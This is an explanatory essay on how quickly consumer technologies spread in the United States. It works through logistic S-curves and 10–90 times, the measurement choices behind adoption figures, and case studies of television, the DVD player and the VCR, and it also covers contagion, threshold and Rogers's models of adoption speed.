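# How long consumer technologies took to spread, and what that shows about technological change

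## What does it mean to say that a technology took ten years to spread?

The diffusion of a technology is its spread over time among the people, households or firms that might use it. Economists and sociologists have studied diffusion since at least the 1950s, at first mostly on farms and later with telephones, television, computers and other technologies. They usually work from a series of penetration figures, which give the share of households, people or firms that have the technology at a given date. For example, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Selected Communications Media* (2003) gives figures for the telephone from 1920 and for television from 1950.

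The durations that people quote come from series like this. Television went from 9% to 87% of American households in ten years. The telephone took most of a century to become nearly universal. People cite both figures when guessing how soon a newer technology will be everywhere. But ten years is only the time television took to rise between two levels on one measure, the share of households that had it. Electronic television was already more than twenty years old when that decade began in January 1950.

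### The S-curve and its formula

Penetration usually follows an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, describe the usual sequence of adopters. People with technical knowledge or a taste for risk adopt first, mainstream users follow once the technology has proved useful, and cautious users wait until it is standard. Growth then stops at a ceiling, the highest penetration the technology reaches. American television's ceiling was about 98% of households, but a ceiling can be much lower. Cable television levelled off at 68% of the households that had a television set.

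The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here y(t) is penetration in year t, L is the ceiling, and t0 is the midpoint, the year when penetration reaches half of L. The steepness, k, sets how quickly the curve climbs, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Long before t0, the term containing e is very large, so y is close to zero. At t0 that term equals 1, so the denominator is 2 and y is L/2. Long after t0, the term approaches zero and y approaches L.

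The same curve results if each year's gain is proportional both to the share that already has the technology and to the room left below the ceiling, or dy/dt = k·y·(1 − y/L). While y is small, penetration grows by a nearly constant percentage (about 17% a year if k is 0.16). The gain in percentage points peaks at the midpoint, where it equals kL/4, and then shrinks as fewer non-users remain. Infections spread in a similar way, and some economists explain diffusion as information passing from users to non-users. Others derive an S-curve without contagion, by assuming that possible users differ and so find the technology worth having at different times. A good fit to the formula therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

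A logistic curve never reaches zero or L, so it has no natural start or end date. Researchers instead measure the time it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, called the 10–90 time. Setting y to 0.1L makes the denominator 10, so e^(−k(t − t0)) = 9 and t = t0 − ln 9 / k. Setting y to 0.9L gives e^(−k(t − t0)) = 1/9 and t = t0 + ln 9 / k. The gap between the two dates is 2 ln 9 / k, which is ln 81 / k, or about 4.39 / k, so the 10–90 time depends only on k and not on the ceiling or the midpoint.

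Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, fitted this curve to national records for technologies ranging from appliances to infrastructure. Their median k was 0.16, which gives a 10–90 time of 27.5 years. That figure depends on how they filtered the data. They kept only series that the curve fitted closely, which removed more than two thirds of the 5,990 they began with. They also removed every fit with a k above 1 because they thought such growth might be implausible. A k above 1 means a 10–90 time under 4.4 years, so their results exclude anything that spread that fast.

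Television fits the formula only roughly. With a ceiling of 98.4%, interpolation between the January figures in *Selected Communications Media* puts television at a tenth of its ceiling at the start of 1950, half in the late spring of 1953, and nine tenths towards the end of 1960. The climb from a tenth to nine tenths therefore took a little under eleven years, which gives a k of about 0.4. On a true logistic curve, the lower and upper halves of that climb would last equally long, but television took a little over three years for the lower half and about seven and a half for the upper. A single k still works as a summary of the whole climb, but it doesn't show this difference.

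### Four choices behind every adoption time

The number of years a technology took to spread depends on which event marks the start, what level of adoption marks the end, which population is measured, and what qualifies as having the technology. Changing any of these changes the number, sometimes by a lot.

The time a technology took to spread depends partly on the level at which we stop counting. The share of American television households with cable passed half between February 1988 and February 1989. By 1993 it had passed 90% of its own ceiling, but by 2001, when the series ends, it was still well short of 90% of television households. We can therefore measure how long cable took to reach 90% of its ceiling, but not 90% of households. A technology can also pass the same level twice. The share of American households with a telephone rose above 40% in 1928, fell below that level during the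 Depression, and did not rise above it again until 1942.

The choice of population matters just as much. In June 1955, according to the Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (1960), 67% of households had a television. The figure was 74% among urban households and 42% among households on farms. Farm families reached the halfway mark at least two years after the country as a whole. Some studies measure something other than people or households. The classic research on hybrid corn, a high-yielding seed that American farmers took up from the 1930s, measured the share of corn acreage, so a farmer who tried the seed on a tenth of his land counted only for that tenth. Recorded speeds also tend to differ between household goods and industrial equipment. For technologies that individuals mainly adopt, Greene and colleagues have a median k of 0.22, or 20 years from 10% to 90%.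 For those that firms mainly adopt it is 0.16, and for those with buyers of both kinds 0.12, or nearly 37 years. These groups contain different technologies, so the gap is not simply an effect of counting, but it does make a household figure hard to compare with a business figure.

The choice that readers most easily miss is what counts as "having" a technology. The Early Television Museum's *Estimated U.S. TV Sets and Stations* reproduces an industry estimate that 52.9% of American homes had television at the end of 1952. The household series gives 44.7% for January 1953, only weeks later. The industry estimate is based on 24.3 million sets, which is 52.9% of 46 million, roughly the number of American households at the time. It therefore seems to count every set as a separate home with television. Second sets can explain only part of the gap of about 4 million between sets and homes with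 television, because even in 1955 just 2% of households had more than one set. The rest were presumably in bars, hotels and shops, or no longer worked. By the industry's measure, television reached half of American homes in the autumn of 1952, most of a year earlier than in the household series.

With newer technologies, the gap between owning, trying and regularly using can be even wider. Someone who opened a product once and gave up will count in a survey of whether people have ever used it, but not in a survey of weekly use. Lists of milestones often switch between measures. The Census Bureau's *History and the Census* reports the share of households that owned a computer in 1984 (8%) and the share that used the internet in 1997 (18%), so putting the two on one chart would compare ownership with use. Penetration also leaves out intensity of use, meaning how much people use a technology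 they have. Fink and colleagues cite earlier work by the economist Diego Comin and others, who found that a technology's path in a country typically stops looking logistic once the measure includes intensity.

### When did television start?

The choice of starting event usually distorts the figure most, as with television. The share of American households with a television passed half in about 1954. Here is how long that took from four defensible starting points.

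| Starting event | Date | Years, counting to 1954 | Years, counting to mid-1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic transmission in a laboratory | September 1927 | 27 | 26 |
| Public launch | April 1939 | 15 | 14 |
| Commercial licensing | July 1941 | 13 | 12 |
| Post-war market | 1946 | 8 | 7 |

The two columns of years differ because the annual series has a reading only each January. Television was in 44.7% of households in January 1953 and 55.7% in January 1954. The first reading above half is therefore from 1954, but television probably reached half of households around the middle of 1953. The Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Households With Sets* lists 20.4 million households with television in 1953 and 26.0 million in 1954. Dividing these by the household totals in *Total Households* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, gives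 nearly the same percentages, 44% and 55%.

The penetration series comes from the Television Bureau of Advertising, a trade body, so these figures are less independent than they look. The government's own survey is a better check. It found that 67% of households had television in June 1955, almost exactly what the trade body's figures of 64.5% for January 1955 and 71.8% for January 1956 imply. Secondary accounts can still be wrong. One sentence in the Census Bureau's history says 65% of households had television in 1960, although another passage in the same article correctly gives that level for 1955.

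The starting dates need more care. On 7 September 1927 the inventor Philo Farnsworth sent the image of a single straight line to a receiver in the next room of his San Francisco laboratory. He did not show his system to reporters until 3 September 1928, so counting from a public demonstration gives a figure about a year shorter. EBSCO, a reference publisher, traces a form of television further back, to the mechanical scanning disk that Paul Nipkow invented in Germany in 1884, about seventy years before the halfway mark.

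The 1939 launch was at the New York World's Fair. The electronics company RCA broadcast the opening ceremony on 30 April and sent television sets to department stores. According to the Television Academy, the Federal Communications Commission licensed ten stations to broadcast commercially two years later, and the first advertisement aired on 1 July 1941. Hardly anyone could watch it, since the country had only 7,000 working sets that May, according to a broadcasters' estimate cited by TV Obscurities, a site on television history. Of these, 5,000 were around New York and 50 were in Chicago.

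The war then stopped production of receivers for civilian use from April 1942 until October 1945. A count of years that starts in 1941 therefore includes three and a half years in which families could not buy a new television, and it would be odd to treat those years as evidence of how quickly households adopt new things. Manufacturers made only 6,000 sets in 1946, but they made 179,000 in 1947 and 7.5 million in 1950. By then households were acquiring television at about half a million a month, so the month in which they were counted mattered. The Census Bureau's *Radio and Television Stations, Sets Produced, and Families With Sets* lists two figures for families with television in 1950, 3.9 million from the January series and 5.0 million from the April census.

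The right starting point depends on the question. The count should start in 1927 if the question is how long a laboratory result takes to reach ordinary homes, and in 1946 if it is how fast families buy a product once shops can sell it. Some popular charts start one technology at its invention and another at its first sale, which can create a twenty-year difference between two products that households took up at the same rate.

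### Three things that "speed" can mean

All four measures in the table end with the same few years of rapid buying and differ only in how much of the time before that they include. The gap between 8 and 27 years therefore comes from combining the wait before rapid buying with the rise in ownership that followed, and doesn't show how eagerly Americans bought television sets. The share of households that ownership eventually reaches is a separate matter from both.

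The economist Zvi Griliches drew these distinctions in *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the study that founded much of the field. Griliches fitted logistic curves to individual states and crop districts and reduced the differences between them to three numbers: origins, slopes and ceilings. The origin is the date when adoption got going in an area. Griliches traced late origins to suppliers, because farmers had nothing to adopt until breeders had developed hybrids suited to their area and seed producers had entered it. An early start does not guarantee fast adoption, although farmers in Iowa both started earlier than farmers in Alabama and went from 10% to 90% faster.

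For a consumer product, the wait ends at takeoff, when sales growth turns from slow to rapid. Television took off around 1947 or 1948, some twenty years after Farnsworth transmitted an image of a straight line. Half of American households had a set only five or six years after takeoff. Whether television spread slowly or quickly depends on which of these two periods is measured.

The logistic formula has parameters for the steepness (k), the ceiling (L) and the midpoint (t0), but none for the wait before the climb alone. The midpoint can be late because a technology started late or because it climbed slowly. The date when it passes 10% of its ceiling, t0 − ln 9 / k, is a better marker of when the wait ended. Because k measures the climb relative to the ceiling, a technology that levels off at 20% of households can have the same k and the same 10–90 time as one that levels off at 98%, even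 though the second adds nearly five times as many households a year at its fastest.

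## How long did television, the DVD player and other household technologies take?

The table below shows when thirteen technologies reached 10%, 50% and 75% of American households. The percentages are of all households rather than of each technology's ceiling, because several of the ceilings are in doubt. The telephone, television and the video cassette recorder (VCR) have a reading for every year. Most of the others have readings several years apart, so the table gives the range of years in which each must have crossed the level. An asterisk marks a date that depends at least partly on a survey of individual people, and a dash marks a date or interval that can't be determined from the readings.

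| Technology | 10% | 50% | 75% | Years from 10% to 50% | Years from 50% to 75% | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | before 1920 | 1946 | 1957 | over 26 | 11 | 98% (1979) |
| Electric lighting | before 1920 | 1920–29 | 1929–40 | – | up to 20 | 94% (1950) |
| Radio | before 1930 | 1930–40 | 1940–47 | – | up to 17 | 99% (from 1970) |
| Mechanical refrigerator | 1920–40 | 1940–50 | 1940–50 | up to 30 | up to 10 | 80% (1950) |
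| Television (black-and-white at first) | 1950 | 1953 | 1956 | 3 | 3 | 99% (2009–11) |
| Colour television | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Microwave oven | before 1992 | before 1992 | after 1992 | – | – | 74% (1992) |
| VCR | 1983 | 1987 | 1992 | 4 | 5 | 86% (2001) |
| Personal computer | 1984–96* | 1998–2000* | after 2006 | 2–16 | over 6 | 73% (2006) |
| Mobile phone | before 1995* | 1995–2000* | 2004–06* | – | 4–11 | 98% (2025) |
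| Internet | before 1997 | 1998–2000* | 2006–18 | – | 6–20 | 84% (2018) |
| DVD player | 1999–2000* | 2002–04* | 2004–05* | 2–5 | up to 3 | 88% (2010) |
| Smartphone | – | – | – | – | – | 92% (2021) |

### Gaps, breaks and changes of definition

The telephone, radio, television and VCR dates come from *Selected Communications Media*, but even these annual series have breaks. Telephone penetration is listed as 98% in 1979 and 93% in 1980, but the figures from 1980 onwards are not comparable with the earlier ones, so the drop is not evidence that households gave up their telephones. The VCR figures are shares of homes with television, which makes them slightly higher than shares of all homes. That difference can't explain the whole gap between the series, which puts VCR ownership at 75.0% of television homes in 1992, and a Census Bureau survey that found a VCR in 68.8% of all households that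 year.

The dates for electricity depend on a few scattered figures. econlife's *technology and the gender gap* (2014) puts electric lighting in 35% of American families in 1920, 38 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York. The Census Bureau found it in 78.7% of occupied homes in 1940. By 1950, only 6% of all dwellings lacked electric lights, but 22% of those on farms still did, according to the Bureau's *Heating Equipment and Type of Heating and Cooking Fuel*. The 1929 figure of 68% is the weakest in the table because it comes from a study guide, Shmoop's *The 1920s Statistics*. Without it, we could say only that electricity passed half of homes some time between 1920 and 1940. *Penetration Rates of Consumer Technologies*, a chart from about 1999, starts earlier, in 1876, but its notes list the household totals up to 1900 and most of the electricity figures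 for 1908 to 1920 as staff estimates.

How quickly the refrigerator spread depends largely on whether refrigerators cooled by ice count. In 1920, econlife reports, 1% of families had a mechanical refrigerator and 48% had one cooled by ice. Counting both kinds would put refrigerators in close to half of homes before electric models were common. *Living Standards in U.S.*, a newspaper report of census results from 1951, says that four homes in ten had mechanical refrigeration in 1940 and eight in ten by 1950. A logistic curve through the figures for 1920 and 1940 would pass 10% in about 1931, but this is little more than a guess because it relies on only two readings twenty years apart.

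The computer, mobile phone and internet rows combine household surveys with surveys of individuals. The National Science Foundation's table *Americans' acquisition of high-technology products* (2006) reproduces answers that individuals gave to the Pew Research Center. Tom's Hardware's *DVD players now more common in U.S. households than VCRs* (2006) reports household figures from Nielsen, the audience-measurement company. In Pew's 2004 survey, 73% of people had a home computer, and two years later Nielsen found that 73.4% of households had one. The two surveys probably measure somewhat different things, since it seems unlikely that computers stopped spreading in between.

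The Census Bureau found that about 95% of households had a computing device by 2021, but that count includes smartphones and tablets, so it can't extend the computer row. The 92% in the smartphone row is also too broad, because it covers any portable wireless computer. Colour television is missing because the television series counts homes with any kind of set, so it doesn't record when a family replaced a black-and-white set with a colour one.

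### Where the popular charts get their numbers

Our World in Data's *Share of United States households using specific technologies*, which runs from 1860 to 2019, is a ready-made alternative to assembling figures from separate sources. It began with a dataset compiled by the technology analyst Horace Dediu. Our World in Data traced his sources and rebuilt the series from them. The well over a dozen sources include a 1942 study of building cycles, a Federal Reserve paper on container shipping, a newspaper graphic and World Bank figures. Another is Bowden and Offer's *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (1994), which found that appliances for housework spread more slowly than those for entertainment.

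Despite the title, many of the series don't measure households. The description that accompanies the data, *Technology Diffusion (Comin and Hobijn (2004) and others)*, lists smartphones, tablets and e-book readers as shares of adults, and podcasts as the share of people aged 12 or over who have ever listened to one. Automatic transmission and power steering are measured as shares of cars produced, so they could reach 100% while most families still drove older cars. The electricity series originally measured people, but Our World in Data treats it as a household series, reasoning that 100% of people must include all households.

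Some individual lines also combine data from different sources. For dishwashers, microwaves, refrigerators and several other appliances, the figures for 1992 to 2011 come from the Census Bureau and the earlier ones from a paper by three economists. A jump or a flat stretch around 1992 could come from the change of source. Some technologies appear twice, as "washer" and "washing machine" or "computer" and "microcomputer", and anyone who uses the data has to pick one.

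The dataset is still useful, but people who reuse it tend to leave out these differences. DataHub's *Technology Adoption Rates in the United States* takes seven of the series and describes them together as shares of "households or population". It then says that the telephone took roughly 80 years to approach saturation, while the smartphone reached majority use in about a decade. The telephone figure is the time households took to go from early adoption to nearly full coverage, whereas the smartphone figure is the time it took for half of adults to have one. Comparing them therefore doesn't show whether newer technologies spread faster.

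### Television from 1950 to 1965

Television is the best-documented technology in the table. The household series comes from the trade body TVB, whose *National Television Penetration Trends* credits the numbers to Nielsen. According to these figures, 9.0% of households had television in 1950, 64.5% in 1955, 87.1% in 1960 and 92.6% in 1965. The number of homes with television grew by about 27 million from 1950 to 1955, 15 million from 1955 to 1960 and 7 million from 1960 to 1965. More than half of that last increase only kept pace with growth in the number of households.

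The Nielsen figures closely match the Census Bureau's. In January 1958, the Bureau found television in 83% of households, compared with 83.2% in the Nielsen series. In the 1960 Census, 46 million of 53 million homes, or 87%, had at least one set. One sentence in the Bureau's history gives 65% for that year, which is inconsistent with those counts.

We can calculate a 10–90 time from two readings by rearranging the logistic formula as ln(y / (L − y)) = k(t − t0). The steepness k is the change in that logarithm divided by the number of years between the readings. For television, with a ceiling L of 100%, the logarithm rose from −2.31 in 1950 to 0.60 in 1955. That rise of 2.91 in five years gives a k of about 0.58 and a 10–90 time, 4.39 / k, of about 7.5 years.

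On a clean logistic curve, any pair of readings would give the same 10–90 time, but television's readings don't. The figures for 1950 and 1960 give 10.4 years, and those for 1950 and 1965 give 13.6. Using a ceiling of 98.4% instead of 100% only lowers the first estimate to 10.1 years. The estimates differ because the second half of the climb was slow. By June 1955, television was in 80% of households in the Northeast but only 53% of those in the South, and four years later the South had still reached only 79%. A wrong date can change the result even more than the choice of readings. Dating the 65% reading to 1960 would give a 10–90 time of 15 years, twice what the correct date gives.

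The VCR spread in much the same lopsided way thirty years later. If its ceiling was 86.2% of television homes, the level it had reached in 2001, then by interpolation it reached a tenth of that ceiling in the autumn of 1983, half in the autumn of 1986 and nine tenths in the spring of 1993. Going from a tenth to half took three years, and going from half to nine tenths took nearly seven.

### The DVD player from 1997 to 2010

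The DVD player went on sale in the United States in the spring of 1997. Most early figures come from the Consumer Electronics Association (CEA), the manufacturers' trade body, and count players shipped to dealers. According to Digital Broadcasting's *It's Official* (1999), the CEA recorded about 349,000 in 1997 and 1.08 million in 1998. The Digital Bits' *CEA DVD Player Sales*, a later list of the CEA's monthly figures, gives 315,000 for 1997. It shows shipments rising to 4.0 million in 1999 and 12.7 million in 2001, and peaking at 22.0 million in 2003.

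A second industry group, the Digital Entertainment Group, counted differently. Its figures, given in Digital TV News's *DEG Year-End 2006 Home Entertainment Sales Update* (2007), include portable players, home-theatre systems and televisions with a built-in player. It counted 37 million sales for 2004, while the CEA's list has 20 million. The group also estimated that by the end of 2006 Americans had bought nearly 200 million players, but only about 88 million households had one. Sales are therefore a poor guide to how many households own a player once people start buying a second one.

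The usual source for DVD player ownership is the Pew survey in the NSF table, which found that 16% of Americans had one in 2000, 44% in 2002 and 76% in 2004. With a ceiling of 100%, these three points lie almost exactly on a logistic curve with a k of about 0.70, which gives a 10–90 time of 6.3 years. However, ownership never reached 100%. Nielsen's *Bigger TVs, DVR and Wi-Fi among Hot U.S. Home Technology Trends* (2010) found DVD players in 87.9% of homes, a share that was no longer growing. With a ceiling of 88%, the first and last points give a k of 0.84 and a 10–90 time of about 5 years, though the middle point fits less well.

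Pew's first figure, 16% of people, looks too high for standalone players alone. Manufacturers had shipped 13.9 million of them by the end of 2000, enough for only about 14% of the roughly 103 million households even if each went to a different home. Part of the difference could come from larger families, which count for more in a survey of people and may have been more likely to own a player. Respondents may also have counted the DVD drive in a computer or games console, which the CEA left out of its shipment figures.

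The trade body seems to change its definition between statements in the same way. In Sound & Vision's *DVD Now in One of Every Three Homes*, the CEA reports DVD in a third of homes by October 2001, although enough stand-alone players had been shipped by then for only about a fifth. The CEA's figure presumably included consoles and computer drives, because its survey asked about plans to buy those as well as players. More than two years later, in Stereophile's *Video Hot, Audio Not*, the CEA put DVD players in just 50% of households. Pew's figure for the same year was 76%. The table therefore has to allow two years for when DVD players passed half of homes.

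Nielsen's household figures make a fairer comparison with television. They show DVD players in 6.7% of homes in 1999 and 81.2% in the third quarter of 2006. This gives a 10–90 time of about 6 years with a ceiling of 88%, or 7.5 years with a ceiling of 100%. The 1999 figure has the same weakness as Pew's, because 6.7% of households is more than the number of players shipped by the end of that year. If the true figure was nearer 5%, the 10–90 time was slightly shorter.

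The DVD player took roughly 5 to 7.5 years and television roughly 7.5 to 13.6, depending on the readings and the ceiling used. The DVD player was probably faster, and over the whole climb it may have taken little more than half as long. But the difference is probably only a few years, even though the two products came half a century apart.

### What "fastest selling" meant

In November 1999 the CEA declared the DVD player the fastest-selling consumer electronics product in history. The ranking was "based on sales during the first three years of a product's introduction", as the CEA explained in Widescreen Review's *December Caps Strong Year In Video Sales* (2000), rather than on the share of households that owned one. At the time of the announcement, only about 5% of households had a DVD player, according to Sound & Vision's *The Fastest-Selling Consumer Electronics Product in History*.

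That measure counts units shipped to dealers, so it favours products launched when there were more households. The country had 43 million households in 1950 and 103 million in 2000. Manufacturers had shipped 5.4 million DVD players by the end of 1999, the format's third year. There were 1.2 million television sets by the end of 1948, the third year of the post-war television market, according to the Early Television Museum. The DVD player was ahead by more than four to one in units, but only by two to one per household, with 5.3 players per hundred homes against 2.6 television sets.

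The DVD player's lead over television in the first three years depends on the starting year. If we count from 1947, when television production first became substantial, television had 9 sets per hundred homes after three years, more than the DVD player. The lead was also gone five years after launch, when both had reached about 25 per hundred homes, counting from 1946 for television and 1997 for the DVD player.

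The CEA was mainly comparing the DVD player with more recent products, and its claim holds up well against those. In Sound & Vision's *1997 was Record-Setting Year for Video Products* (1998), the same trade body said that CD players had reached 8% of households after five years on the market, and VCRs 6%. It expected DVD players to reach 7% by the end of 2001. According to Nielsen's figures, they were already near that level two years early. European manufacturers made a similar comparison. *DVD overcomes natural format shift resistance* gives 5.84 million DVD players for the first three years in Europe, including a forecast for most of the third, against 1.12 million CD players and 855,000 VCRs.

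Still, a product's success in its first three years is little guide to how far it will eventually spread. The industry's "benchmark of success" was 10% of households, according to Widescreen Review, and the DVD player had not reached it when the CEA made its announcement. The CEA soon made a similar claim for digital television. According to HDTV Magazine's *CEA*, the CEA's economist projected that in its first four years on the market, digital television would surpass computers, VCRs, CD players and colour televisions in both yearly unit sales growth and dollar sales. The fourth year was 2001, for which the CEA was still forecasting more sales than in the previous three years combined.

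### How the VCR and the DVD player declined

Sales of DVD players levelled off while ownership was still rising. The CEA's count of shipments peaked in 2003, and the Digital Entertainment Group's broader count peaked in 2004. Between the third quarters of 2005 and 2006, ownership rose by about 6%, or at most about 7 million homes. The group counted 33 million players sold in 2006, so most must have gone to homes that already had one. Disc shipments were also flat, at about 1.66 billion in both 2005 and 2006.

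Nielsen's 2010 survey found DVD player ownership down 0.6% from the previous quarter. The sample had only 1,372 households, so a change that small could easily be chance, and the survey can't show exactly when ownership peaked. Ownership clearly fell later. *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* reports that fewer than 30% of households had a DVD player by 2025 and attributes the decline to streaming.

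The VCR at first declined much more slowly than it had spread. Nielsen found one in 88.6% of homes in 1999, 79.2% in 2006 and 70.2% in 2010, a loss of about 18 percentage points in eleven years. Between 1984 and 1995 it had gained about 70. Ownership was still at 70.2% in 2010 even though film studios had stopped releasing films on cassette by then. That figure probably includes many VCRs that people no longer used, since household surveys count machines whether or not they are in use. Manufacturers made the last VCRs in 2016.

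The landline telephone stayed near its peak far longer but has since fallen further, to about 20% of households by 2025. Television has barely declined. It was in 96.8% of households in 2024, compared with a high of 98.9% from 2009 to 2011 that was partly the result of a change in Nielsen's estimates.

Replacement also affects how we should read a ceiling. The DVD player's 88% may be the share of homes that would ever have wanted one, or only the share that had one when streaming began to replace it. In the second case, if streaming had arrived later, the DVD player would have had a higher ceiling and a longer 10–90 time, even with the same rate of adoption up to 88%.

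## Why do some technologies spread faster than others?

If every household knew about a new product at launch and valued it equally, they would all buy it at once or not at all, and adoption would not follow an S-curve. Explanations of gradual diffusion therefore assume that households differ in some way. In contagion models, households hear about the product at different times. In threshold models, they may all know about it from the start, but they are willing to pay different prices.

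### Contagion and falling prices

In the simplest contagion model, a household adopts a product as soon as it hears about it from someone who has it. Suppose ten of the 1,000 households in a town own a new gadget. Each year, every owner recommends it to one household chosen at random, and no two owners choose the same household. Every household that hears the recommendation buys the gadget unless it already has one. The number of owners rises from 10 to 20 in the first year, then to 39, 77 and 149 over the next three. It nearly doubles each year because almost all the households that hear the recommendation don't have the gadget yet.

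By the end of the sixth year, 474 households have the gadget, so almost half of the next year's recommendations go to households that already own one. The town still gains 249 owners in the seventh year, more than in any other, because so many people are now recommending the gadget. It gains 200 in the eighth year and only 71 in the ninth, when few households are left to persuade. Recommendations can't start until someone owns the gadget, so the Bass model, a standard forecasting formula in marketing, also includes people who adopt because of advertising or news coverage alone.

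Contagion models usually assume that the product stays the same and that everyone has the same tastes, as Woo and Magee (2017) point out in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*. Threshold models drop both assumptions. In them, each household buys once the price falls below what the product is worth to it, whether or not the neighbours have one.

For example, suppose every household will buy the gadget once it costs no more than a tenth of the household's yearly income. Incomes follow a bell curve centred on $4,000 with a standard deviation of $1,000, so about two thirds of households earn between $3,000 and $5,000. The price starts at $600, which only households with at least $6,000 a year will pay, and then falls by $50 a year.

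| Year | Price | Households that own it | Contagion curve with the same 10–90 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $600 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 1 | $550 | 6.7% | 7.1% |
| 2 | $500 | 15.9% | 15.3% |
| 3 | $450 | 30.9% | 29.8% |
| 4 | $400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | $350 | 69.1% | 70.2% |
| 6 | $300 | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| 7 | $250 | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| 8 | $200 | 97.7% | 96.9% |

The price falls by the same amount every year, but ownership rises by 4 percentage points in the first year, 19 in the fourth and 4 again in the eighth. Most households have incomes near the middle of the bell curve, so the same price cut adds far more buyers there than at either end. Ownership takes about five years to rise from 10% to 90% of households. That time would double if the price fell by only $25 a year and halve if incomes were half as spread out.

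Actual incomes have a long tail of rich households, but the logarithm of income is roughly bell-shaped. A price that falls by a constant percentage each year moves along this logarithmic scale at a steady pace, so adoption still follows an S-curve. How fast prices fall depends partly on the firms that make the product. The Economics Observatory's *How do new technologies spread across the global economy* attributes the pattern of diffusion largely to changes in price and quality, which depend on what happens in the supplying industries.

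We can't tell from the curve alone which process is at work. The last column of the table uses the logistic formula, which describes spread by contagion, with the same midpoint and 10–90 time as the price example. The two sets of figures never differ by much more than one percentage point. A survey of 1,000 households couldn't reliably detect that difference, because its margin of error is about three points near the midpoint. Tankwa (2026) uses examples such as solar and wind power to argue for treating S-curves as empirical regularities rather than causal mechanisms.

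To separate the two explanations, we need to know who bought and what happened when the price changed. If the price in the example stayed at $450, ownership would stop at 31% under the threshold model but keep rising under contagion. The threshold model also implies that the richest households buy first, while contagion implies that buyers cluster around earlier buyers. The difference matters to a government that wants to speed up adoption, because a subsidy does little for people who have never heard of the product, and publicity does little for people who can't afford it.

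Both processes can also operate together. Gonçalves, Laguna and Iglesias (2012), in *Why, when, and how fast innovations are adopted*, simulated people who each have their own resistance to a product, between 0 and 1. A person adopts when the product's appeal plus the pull of imitation exceeds that resistance. The appeal, A, is the same for everyone, and the pull is J multiplied by the share who have already adopted. With A at 0.01 and J at 1, 1% of people adopt at once, and imitation adds another 1% each round until everyone has adopted after 100 rounds. If J is slightly lower, at 0.9, the second round adds only 0.9% and the third 0.81%, and adoption stops at 10% instead of reaching everyone.

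When J is 1, adoption in this model rises in a straight line because Gonçalves and colleagues spread resistance evenly between 0 and 1, rather than bunching most households in the middle as in the price example. So imitation doesn't automatically produce an S-curve. Small groups can also have a large effect. In one large simulation, making just 2% of people averse to following the crowd halved the share who eventually adopted.

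### Rogers's five attributes

Neither mechanism explains by itself why one product catches on faster than another. The best-known attempt to do so comes from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose book *Diffusion of Innovations* first appeared in 1962. Rogers listed five attributes of a product, as possible users perceive them:

- Relative advantage is how much better the product is than what people use already, allowing for its cost.
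- Compatibility is how well it fits people's values, habits and needs, and the things they already know.
- Complexity is how hard it is to understand and use. This is the only one of the five that slows adoption.
- Trialability is how easily people can try it without spending much time or money.
- Observability is how easily people can see others benefiting from it.

These attributes overlap with the two mechanisms. A large relative advantage makes the product worth more to each household, so more households will buy it at a given price. People learn about a visible product by seeing others use it. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration*, which works through Rogers's list with examples, adds that uncertainty links several of the attributes. People who aren't sure whether a product will help them can wait, try it, or watch someone else use it. They can also buy it while still unsure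 if the advantage is large enough to leave a margin for error.

Rogers also thought that speed depends on who makes the decision, how news travels, what the society is like and how hard people promote the product. Products spread fastest when an authority orders their use and most slowly when many people must decide together. But Rogers considered the five attributes most important, claiming that they explain 49% to 87% of the variation in the speed of adoption. Other works often repeat these figures, including Legal Evolution (2017), which presents the attributes as the most important of Rogers's groups of variables.

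The source of those percentages is hard to trace. Reaction Wheel reports that the fifth edition of the book cites the fourth edition for them, and that a search for independent confirmation found only other academics citing Rogers. Even if the source were clear, the share of variation explained would apply only to the innovations and people studied. A sample of similar farm tools would give a different percentage from one that included both seeds and satellites.

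Hindsight is also a problem, because people who have bought something and like it will probably rate its advantages highly. Their ratings could be a result of adoption as much as a cause. Analysts face the same problem. In *Diagnosing the DVD Disappointment*, Coplan (2006) rated the DVD player well on every attribute in Rogers's list, but by then most American homes had one. Blu-ray, which Gonçalves and colleagues mention as a product that did not win its market easily, would have scored about as well on ease of use, trial and visibility. Its weak point was presumably relative advantage, because DVDs already looked good enough to most people. That explanation is plausible, but Rogers's list has no fixed weights for the attributes, so analysts can decide which ones mattered after they know the outcome. A proper test would have people score products before launch, including products that later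 failed.

### Telephones, televisions and computers

The attributes are more useful for comparing products that are alike in most ways. Mobile phones and landlines both let people talk at a distance, but mobile phones spread far faster. According to *Macroscopic and microscopic perspectives for adoption of technologies in the USA*, mobile phone adoption rose by an average of about 6 percentage points a year and landline adoption by about 1.

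Landlines spread more slowly than mobile phones partly because early subscribers could call only each other, so a telephone was of little use until many people had one. The first mobile phone could call every existing phone, and nearly every American home had a landline by then. People were also used to arranging their lives by telephone after decades of doing so, so nobody needed to explain what a mobile phone was for.

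The mobile phone spread slowly at first, even though its owners could call anyone with a phone. On Woo and Magee's figures, it took about eleven years from its launch in 1983 to reach 10% of American households, and then about seven more to reach 50%. Early mobile phones were too expensive for many households, and a landline at home already covered most people's needs.

A product spreads much faster if it is useful on the first evening, as television and the personal computer show. Television went from 10% to 25% of American households in little more than a year and, according to Reaction Wheel, from 25% to 75% in five years. Reaction Wheel gives nine and fifteen years for the personal computer. It also gives four years for television's rise from 10% to 25%, but that can't be right, because the annual household series shows television passing 50% only three years after it passed 10%. The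 gap between the two products is therefore larger than Reaction Wheel's figures suggest.

Reaction Wheel attributes the computer's slow spread mainly to complexity. People took a television home, put up the aerial and watched a programme, but someone who brought home a computer in 1981 had to work out what to do with it. Complexity is surely part of the explanation, but the timing suggests that the internet mattered too. In Woo and Magee's figures, the computer took ten years to go from 10% to 30% of households and only four to go from 30% to 50%. Those four years were roughly 1996 to 2000, when households were also connecting to the internet. Computers were getting cheaper and somewhat easier to use, but the internet was also an important complement to them, as the programmes already on the air were to television when it launched.

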